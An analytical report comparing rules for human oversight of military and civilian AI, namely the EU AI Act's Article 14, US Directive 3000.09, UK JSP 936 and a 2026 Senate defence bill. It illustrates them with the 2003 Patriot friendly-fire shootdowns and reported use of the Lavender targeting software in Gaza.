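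Each major British defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have proper assurance. The organisation's executive board must give the second permanent under-secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors could check. If a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, staff must safely halt its development or use until they can manage the risks. The senior officer must be satisfied that AI from abroad meets British policy before British forces use it. When Britain shares its own AI with allies, the officer need only check "as far as possible" that they will use it in line with that policy.

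"Tailoring" makes the whole policy more flexible by letting a team that cannot meet a requirement depart from it after assessing and managing the extra risk. The cover note calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to plan a route towards compliance. This acknowledges that the technology is immature, but it makes a breach hard to identify, because a team that has missed a requirement may still be following its plan.

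### The European white paper and the international principles

The European Defence Agency, which supports cooperation among EU defence ministries, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* on 9 May 2025. The ministries had approved the text in December 2024. One chapter covers the law that applies to particular use cases and scenarios. The white paper does not create legal duties, so it cannot fill the gap left by the AI Act's military exclusion, and each ministry decides what to do with it.

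The European Defence Agency's annex *AI Use Cases for Defence* attaches coded requirements to imagined operations. In a fast-moving tactical case, the operator needs a clear, interpretable view of the system's status to understand the decision and its consequences. This keeps the part of the AI Act's human oversight rules that concerns understanding a system. The annex applies it to a "contested environment" where needs keep changing, so the people in charge also have to keep the AI effective and up to date. As part of a white paper, the annex cannot establish the civilian model's outside checks, fines or complaints process. It gives designers and buyers a checklist, which they could make binding by writing it into a contract.

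Three sets of voluntary international principles exist alongside these documents. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They remain the alliance's common text, and Britain describes its own five principles as closely aligned with them. When Britain issued JSP 936, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard that would allow suppliers to be tested against the NATO principles.

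The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a US-led statement from 2023 that more than fifty states have endorsed. Its measures include legal reviews, training, testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is voluntary, but the 2024 framework required US military use of AI to adhere to it, which gave it some force within the US government. NSPM-11 doesn't mention the declaration, so it did not withdraw the US endorsement, but the requirement to follow the declaration ended along with the rest of the framework.

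REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half of the attending states endorsed the outcome document, and neither the United States nor China did. The United States had supported the Seoul document, so agreement had narrowed among the states with the most advanced military AI.

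### What outsiders can check

The public evidence of compliance mostly shows that governments have set up procedures. In the United States, M-24-10 required civilian agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were exempt, though the Pentagon had to release aggregate figures on uses within the rule's scope. Under the national security framework, agencies gave lists of their high-impact uses to the national security adviser, not to the public. Oversight officials had to publish as much of their annual reports as secrecy allowed. The public waiver count would have shown how common exceptions were, but not which systems had them or why.

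The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements from the officers responsible for AI in defence organisations. Seventeen organisations had appointed such an officer, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry judged its implementation of responsible AI to be "at a formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and governance. It also said the officers do not develop, test or certify systems. Their statements are therefore evidence about their organisations' procedures and do not show that a particular targeting tool works.

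The ministry's summary also gives a little evidence on incident reporting. It describes early success with working-level officers who report AI incidents and pass problems up to the senior officer, and compares this arrangement to military safety and mishap programmes. The model extends a system the forces already know and does not involve a civilian regulator.

Outside advisers heard about some of this work before the policy was published in November 2024. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed the panel on how they were putting the policy into practice. The panel includes critics as well as defence staff, but it only advises and cannot stop a project.

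Outsiders can see who approves a "major" risk but cannot check how a team decides that a risk is major. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for the ethical risk assessment, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a public handbook from the Defence AI Centre on the evidence the ministry expects from developers and suppliers at each stage of a system's life. The handbook helps companies prepare, but it does not show how the ministry judged any system.

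### Rules that one signature can end

Critics of internal rules object that whoever issued them can withdraw them. The American framework, the clearest example, lasted just over 19 months and ended without a vote in Congress. Its text gave no one an enforceable right, so the people it protected could not go to court to defend it. JSP 936 has the same weakness. The ministry must review it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026, and the ministry could weaken it then without asking Parliament.

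The civilian comparison complicates this objection, because M-24-10 was also an executive memorandum and lasted only a year. But it had support from statute. Congress had directed OMB to issue guidance of this kind and had required agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. The new administration could change the civilian guidance a great deal, but it could not leave agencies without any. The national security framework rested on a presidential memorandum, and Trump cancelled it up to three months before its replacement was due. Legislators can weaken statutes too, as the EU's did when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but they had to pass an amending regulation in public to do it.

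Defenders of internal rules can argue that armed forces follow their own orders more reliably than outside rules. The person giving an order can discipline whoever receives it, while a civilian inspector may lack the security clearance to see the system. The British record gives this argument some support, since seventeen organisations appointed officers within a year of the policy, while the AI Act's high-risk duties have yet to apply to anyone. But appointing an officer is one of the easiest duties to meet. A better test would be how often teams halted a system or accepted a substantial delay because JSP 936 required it, but the ministry's summary covers appointments, training and procedures instead.

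Even if the reply is right, it only shows that people obey a rule while it is in force, and the same chain of command can quickly remove the rule. NSPM-11 requires the defence secretary and the heads of the intelligence and other national security agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with the memorandum and to review them every year.

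## Human oversight in the AI Act and human judgment in US weapons policy

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update policies including Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons. The directive is the closest American military counterpart to Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight. Both require designers to leave people some control over what a machine does. But Article 14 is about people who oversee a system while it runs, whereas the directive lets a commander make the important decisions before launching the weapon.

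### What Article 14 requires

A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and the system's level of autonomy. The provider can build them into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider of hiring software might build a screen that shows why an applicant scored badly, and also instruct employers to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected CVs.

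The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected results;
2. remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
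5. intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Hiring software affects an applicant only when someone acts on its ranking, so the power to override the ranking matters much more than a stop button. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon may need to stop the machine, but an instrument that freezes inside a patient could cause injury, so the designer has to work out what a safe halt would be. A safe halt is even harder to design for a missile in flight, because the missile will still fall somewhere.

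The provision on automation bias demands the least. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency, but nobody has to show that awareness changes their decisions. A warning on the screen and an hour of training might satisfy the provision. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, and it does not require deployers to record how often their staff reject the output. A regulator could still find that someone who approves hundreds of rankings an hour is not overseeing the system effectively, but none has had to decide this because the duty does not apply yet.

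Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras flag a visitor as someone under a ban, two staff members must each confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away. According to Recital 73, the two people may work for different bodies, and one of them may be the system's operator.

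The benefit of a second person depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false match one time in a hundred. If the second checker always follows the first, both will accept it one time in ten. For two people who see the same confidence score on the same screen, the rate will probably fall between these two.

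The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities in these fields have the most reason to identify people at a distance, so legislators could remove the check from much of its likely use.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent, trained overseers with authority and to support them, but the deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources. Neither article specifies how many overseers a system needs. Authority may be harder to provide than competence or training. For example, a recruiter with the formal power to override a system has good reason not to do so if they must explain every override to a manager but never have to explain an acceptance.

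### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is the first major update, according to Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original.

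The directive classifies weapons by whether a person selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select its own targets. A missile that an operator sends against a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few kilometres. A missile that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of target as a specific group.

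Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "unintended engagement" but not this phrase. The phrase does not mean that a person must approve each strike. The think tank CSIS explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the original directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version added neither rule.

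For example, a commander could send a drone to hunt for enemy radar vehicles over one valley for half an hour. The commander chooses the valley, the period and the type of target, but nobody has to approve the particular vehicle that the drone attacks. The drone must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, for instance because a vehicle has driven into the next valley, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator.

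The weapon's controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic, including against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and retest the software after changes to make sure critical safety features still work.

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon also needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. Designs and plans mostly suffice for the first review, but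 the second requires evidence.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes the necessary capabilities | The department has demonstrated that the system, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a regime for monitoring changes that could cause failures |
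| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the approval no longer covers it.

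Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, though they must still meet the directive's rules on design and testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as incoming missiles;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, again by striking objects;
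- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against objects.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and the directive does not require the department to tell anyone outside it about a waiver. The US Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, drafted as an amendment to the US Code, would require the defense secretary to give notice of waivers.

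### Why the two only partly match

| | Articles 14 and 26 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers, for design; deployers, for staffing | The Defense Department's own services, commands and agencies |
| What triggers the duty | Marketing a high-risk system or putting it into service, and then using it | Developing an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, fielding it, changing it substantially, and using it |
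| Who checks | The provider itself, or an outside body for some biometric systems; then national authorities | Senior officials, testers and lawyers inside the department |
| What follows a breach | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market | Refusal of approval; the directive sets no penalty of its own |

Article 14 sets design and staffing requirements to protect the people a system affects, most of whom have no say in how the deployer uses it. The directive governs the use of force, and it mainly tests whether a weapon does what commanders and operators intend, so a weapon that kills exactly the soldiers a commander lawfully chose has worked properly. Senior reviewers must also verify that a design accounts for risks to "non-targets", but this too must be consistent with the commander's and operator's intent.

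The glossary defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Minimising failures means reducing these engagements to acceptable levels while still completing the mission. A strike on the wrong house therefore counts as an unintended engagement, but civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and judged proportionate do not. This is a workable way to decide which deaths count as a malfunction, though it reflects the attacker's point of view.

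Only the two-person check in Article 14 requires people to approve every decision. A lender's software could reject applicants automatically under Article 14 if overseers could monitor it and reverse its decisions, although data protection law restricts some such automated decisions. Neither Article 14 nor the directive generally requires a human in the loop, but they differ in when a person must be able to step in. Article 14 requires this ability throughout the period of use. Under the directive, some weapons must let an operator intervene until the last moment, while others may run unsupervised within limits that someone set beforehand.

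The military rule is stricter in one respect, because before the Pentagon fields a weapon that needs senior review, it must demonstrate that the controls and training allow people to exercise judgment. Most providers of high-risk software assess their own product, and Article 14 does not require them to test whether real overseers catch its errors. A similar demonstration would be useful for civilian software. For example, a provider of hiring tools could add known mistakes to the rankings and measure how many of them recruiters catch.

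The two rules also cover different systems. Article 14's warning about automation bias applies especially to software that gives advice, such as a hiring tool, but the AI Act exempts purely military systems. The directive binds the US military but does not cover software that only gives advice. Neither rule therefore covers a tool that suggests targets to an American officer, although the law of war still applies to the officer's decision. Such a tool is probably the best candidate for extending Article 14 to military use, because the officer, like a recruiter using a hiring tool, must decide whether to follow the software's advice and may trust it too much.

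Outsiders know little about how well the Pentagon's internal checks work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, surveyed ten officials, each building an AI weapon or tool (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Three did not know whether the military would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten positions by February.

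The GAO survey is not evidence that anyone breached Directive 3000.09, because the memo is not a binding instruction, some projects were at an early stage, and the sample included tools for processing surveillance as well as weapons. But senior reviewers must verify monitoring before fielding, and they depend on project staff to know whether it will happen.

Advocates of stronger limits object to the directive itself and to how the department applies it. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version revised the original policy without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The word "appropriate" is a weakness because the department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgment is appropriate. "Meaningful human control", the rival standard from the international debate, also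 needs to be defined, but it at least implies a minimum. The argument for "appropriate" is that a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles need different levels of human involvement.

### The update ordered in June 2026

In its June memorandum, the White House gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was published on 24 July, while the update was pending. No new version of the directive had appeared publicly by October, and the 2023 text presumably remains in force until the department replaces it.

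The secretary may have met the deadline without releasing a public version. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg revealed it in June after reviewing the document, in a report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the 2023 directive was cleared for public release, so keeping its successor secret would be a change of practice.

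The memorandum requires the update to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and to fit a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. AI systems must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which is close to the first and last of the five abilities in Article 14. But it does not use the phrase "human judgment" or specify whether the senior reviews should be kept.

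It also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that the people who use a system be able to stop it, but the Act does not prevent the provider from keeping the ability to disable it.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hasty update. He argued that weaker testing and review could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allied governments might then restrict American bases or flights over their territory. An adversary who understood this, he added, might manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause such an incident. This military argument for safeguards should carry some weight even with officials who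 regard oversight as a burden.

Gallego also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire resulting from the recommendations of decision-support systems, which the current directive does not cover. He asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body that works on these weapons, has staff who specialise in reducing civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that congressional Democrats similarly fear that the administration wants to undermine safety protocols and human input.

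Part of the dispute is about definitions, which Tan argues should be updated but not overhauled. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change: treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. This has some appeal because the drone may matter less than the program that directs it. If the Pentagon adopted the definition, some targeting software would need testing and perhaps senior review for the first time. But it is hard to decide where the chain begins, since a program that translates intercepted phone calls can also influence a strike. If the definition covered such programs, three already busy senior officials could have to review a large amount of ordinary intelligence software.

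### What the Senate bill would add

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the draft National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, would write several of these safeguards into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished work on the draft on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's clauses on autonomy largely follow a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted that text, and the draft also uses substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

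The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", specifies some of what a system must have, and would codify the directive's review process. Five of its clauses, as summarised by the Arms Control Association, can be compared with the older rules.

| Senate draft | Closest rule in the AI Act | Closest rule in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the system | Article 14: people can effectively oversee it during use | Required only of some weapons; others may run unsupervised |
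| Operators have methods to intervene or terminate | Article 14: overseers can intervene or stop the system | Clear procedures to deactivate functions; the weapon breaks off if it cannot stay within its limits |
| Fail-safe mechanisms enable manual control | Article 14: the system can halt in a safe state | Design that minimises the consequences of failure |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Article 14: overseers can monitor operation and detect anomalies | Clear feedback on the system's status |
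| The system keeps records of target selection data and logic | Article 12: automatic logs; Article 26: deployers keep them for at least six months | Technology and data sources that relevant staff can audit |

On supervision, the draft is closer to Article 14 than to the directive. If Congress passed it and the Pentagon read it strictly, the drone over the valley would need someone able to supervise it. It is less clear whether that person would have to watch the drone continuously or just be able to check on it.

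When something goes wrong, Article 14 requires a way to halt the system safely, while the fail-safe clause in the Senate draft requires a way for a person to take control. For an armed drone above a town, handing control to a trained operator may well be safer than halting. But this works only if the operator is ready and knows what the drone was doing, so the fail-safe clause depends heavily on the clause about monitoring data.

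The clause on records may go further than the AI Act. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but does not expressly require a record of the system's "logic" for each result. A record of why software selected a particular building would help investigators distinguish a software error from a commander's misjudgment. But it is hard to say what such a record would contain for a neural network. The developer can store the inputs, scores and model version, but these may not explain why the model produced a high score.

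The similarities do not show that the senators borrowed from Europe. The Arms Control Association traces the text to the directive and the two American bills and does not mention the AI Act. Monitoring, logging and a way to stop a machine are also standard parts of safety engineering, so two groups of drafters could easily have arrived at them separately.

Senator Kelly's provision is meant to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee's draft requires systems that enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The clauses on intervention and fail-safes matter more than this phrase, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop after launch.

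The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That would put into law a safeguard similar to the one in the 2024 framework that Trump cancelled. The draft would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

The committee behind the bill largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that systems work under realistic conditions, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The testing requirement would have limited value if the office had too few testers. Another clause would create a repository of incidents and near misses.

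### Speed and jamming

The main practical objection to human supervision is that combat can be too fast for it. A ship's crew has 20 seconds to respond to missiles that travel one kilometre a second and come into view 20 kilometres away. If ten missiles arrive together and an operator must approve each shot, the operator has two seconds per missile and will either approve every shot or lose the ship. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine extends this reasoning beyond missile defence, predicting that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

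Directive 3000.09 already covers the ship's defences. The operator can switch them on, watch them and stop them, but does not approve each shot. This is possible because the targets are objects, the area is small and the ship's own people are in danger if the system fails to fire. Even here, being able to stop the guns helps only if the operator can recognise a mistake in time, and evidence from real air defence systems gives some reason to doubt that operators always can.

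The argument from speed is much weaker for planned attacks. An army that has watched a building for three days doesn't have to decide in two seconds whether to strike it. If its officers have only seconds for each target, that is often because someone decided to strike more targets with the same staff. The April doctrine presents a faster tempo of operations as one result of using AI. Commanders may have good reasons to want a faster tempo, since a slower army can lose soldiers and battles. But in planned attacks the lack of time is partly a choice, and commanders could leave more time for review.

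A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This describes current practice, which the directive does not require, and the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

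A cheap jammer can defeat a distant drone that must abandon its attack whenever it loses the link to its operator, but nobody can stop a drone that carries on without the link. An enemy who learned to imitate the stop command could also switch off a whole fleet, so the directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack.

Limits on time and area are the best available safeguard when a weapon loses contact with its operator, because they work without a communications link. A drone that may attack only in one valley for half an hour can do limited damage even if contact is lost. Under the directive, it may continue within those limits without contact, but it must break off if it can't finish within them and can't reach the operator for further input.

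But fixed limits cannot respond to events. If a convoy of ambulances enters the valley ten minutes after launch, a supervisor with a working link could call off the attack. Without that link, the drone depends on its software to recognise the ambulances. Shorter missions and smaller areas reduce this danger but do not remove it. A commander can also refuse to use such a weapon where civilians are likely to appear, though civilians are harder to avoid in a city than at sea or in a desert.

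The Senate draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, is unclear about what should happen to a drone that has lost its link. A drone that ends its own attack after half an hour arguably has a method of termination, but it is much harder to argue that it has a fail-safe that enables manual control, since the operator cannot reach it. Read strictly, the clause would bar the military from using weapons designed to keep attacking through jamming. It could also be read more loosely, as requiring manual control only while the link works, in which case the operator would lose control when the enemy started jamming.

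## Patriot in 2003 and Lavender in Gaza as tests of human approval

In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. Each time, someone could have prevented the launch. Patriot's software followed programmed criteria and did not learn from data, but its operators faced the same problem as anyone who must approve a machine's output. Official inquiries reconstructed what happened, whereas the evidence on Lavender, software that Israeli intelligence officers say they used to choose targets in Gaza, consists mainly of anonymous claims and an official denial.

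### How Patriot came to fire by default

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes both modes. Its author, Hawley, is an engineering psychologist who had worked on such systems for more than 35 years.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where a radar track is easier to misread. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to take part in each step of an engagement. The Army considered this a success and came to rely on the automatic mode.

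By 2003 Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. The Army also trained operators to trust the software. These practices would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which would look like an excellent result in a laboratory test. But US crews engaged only eleven targets in the whole campaign, and two of the eleven, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The second figure matters more to a person deciding whether to fire. When real threats are rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce alarms that are often false.

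### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, received no answer, and fired in self-defence.

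The Tornado had two ways to identify itself. Its encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. It also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to read it. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

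The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have the full picture of the airspace. The inquiry's description of the battery as "autonomous" refers to this isolation, not to automatic firing.

According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, although the two figures may measure different intervals. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their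 training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A rule that only required a person to approve the launch would not have changed the outcome, because the crew did decide to fire and were permitted to do so on the information they had.

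### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Crews left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system classified a radar track as a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure. The safeguard had turned this routine order into permission to fire, so the first available launcher fired an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. He thinks that the interceptor, searching for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and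 destroyed it.

Central Command's version differs, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which describes a summary of the military's report. In that version, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and told the command centre, which agreed. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain why the operators took a jet for something much faster. Hawley's account does, but it is a personal one written years later.

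In both versions, several posts agreed and none caught the error. If interference caused the false track, the two batteries probably went wrong for the same reason, and the command centre was relying on what they reported. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches could fail in the same way.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board recommended better "friend or foe" equipment, more data sharing between air defence systems, and a protocol that gives operators more oversight and control of major actions. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links to higher headquarters and software that better identifies and classifies aircraft.

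The most drastic change came during the war, after Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was a strict form of human approval, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Luckily for the troops Patriot was protecting, no more ballistic missiles arrived after the change.

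Better training was harder to deliver. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), controllers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley found in his 2007 report that this knowledge had not reached operator training. He also describes crews who trained until the summer of 2006 for a test of upgraded software. They completed the scheduled training without meeting its performance objectives, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent".

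These results suggest that an organisation cannot buy a largely automatic system and then restore control by telling its staff to pay attention. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the operator's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People are bad at that job, and Hawley concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise such a system reliably.

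### Lavender: the claims and the denial

Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in an investigation for the magazine +972, based on accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, the officers said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point.

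According to a passage of the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), officers in the early stages of the war did not have to check why the software had chosen someone or examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. They did this knowing that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases, according to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database. Common Dreams reports that an officer identified as "B." said he had handled dozens of targets a day and added nothing as a human being.

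In a response to the *Guardian*, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

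The two accounts contradict each other on what the software does. They may be compatible on human review, since the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), a legal analysis comparing the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Still, a few officers may have generalised from their own units or from a few weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. Logs showing how long each file was open and how often reviewers rejected a name would settle much of the dispute.

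Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, a conscientious reviewer who looked only at a tool's output could still approve the wrong person as a target.

### How many hours the claimed figures imply

The calculation below depends entirely on the press claims. It assumes that reviewers checked each of 37,000 people once, which nobody has established, and compares the reported 20-second check with two longer ones.

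| Time per person | Total reviewer hours | Days for 20 reviewers working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (claimed) | about 206 | 1.3 |
| 10 minutes | about 6,170 | 39 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 231 |

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check the whole list in about five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake, and a check that the target was male would have removed hardly any of the men among them. Spending an hour on each name would take ten reviewer hours for every mistaken name found, if the reviewers caught them all.

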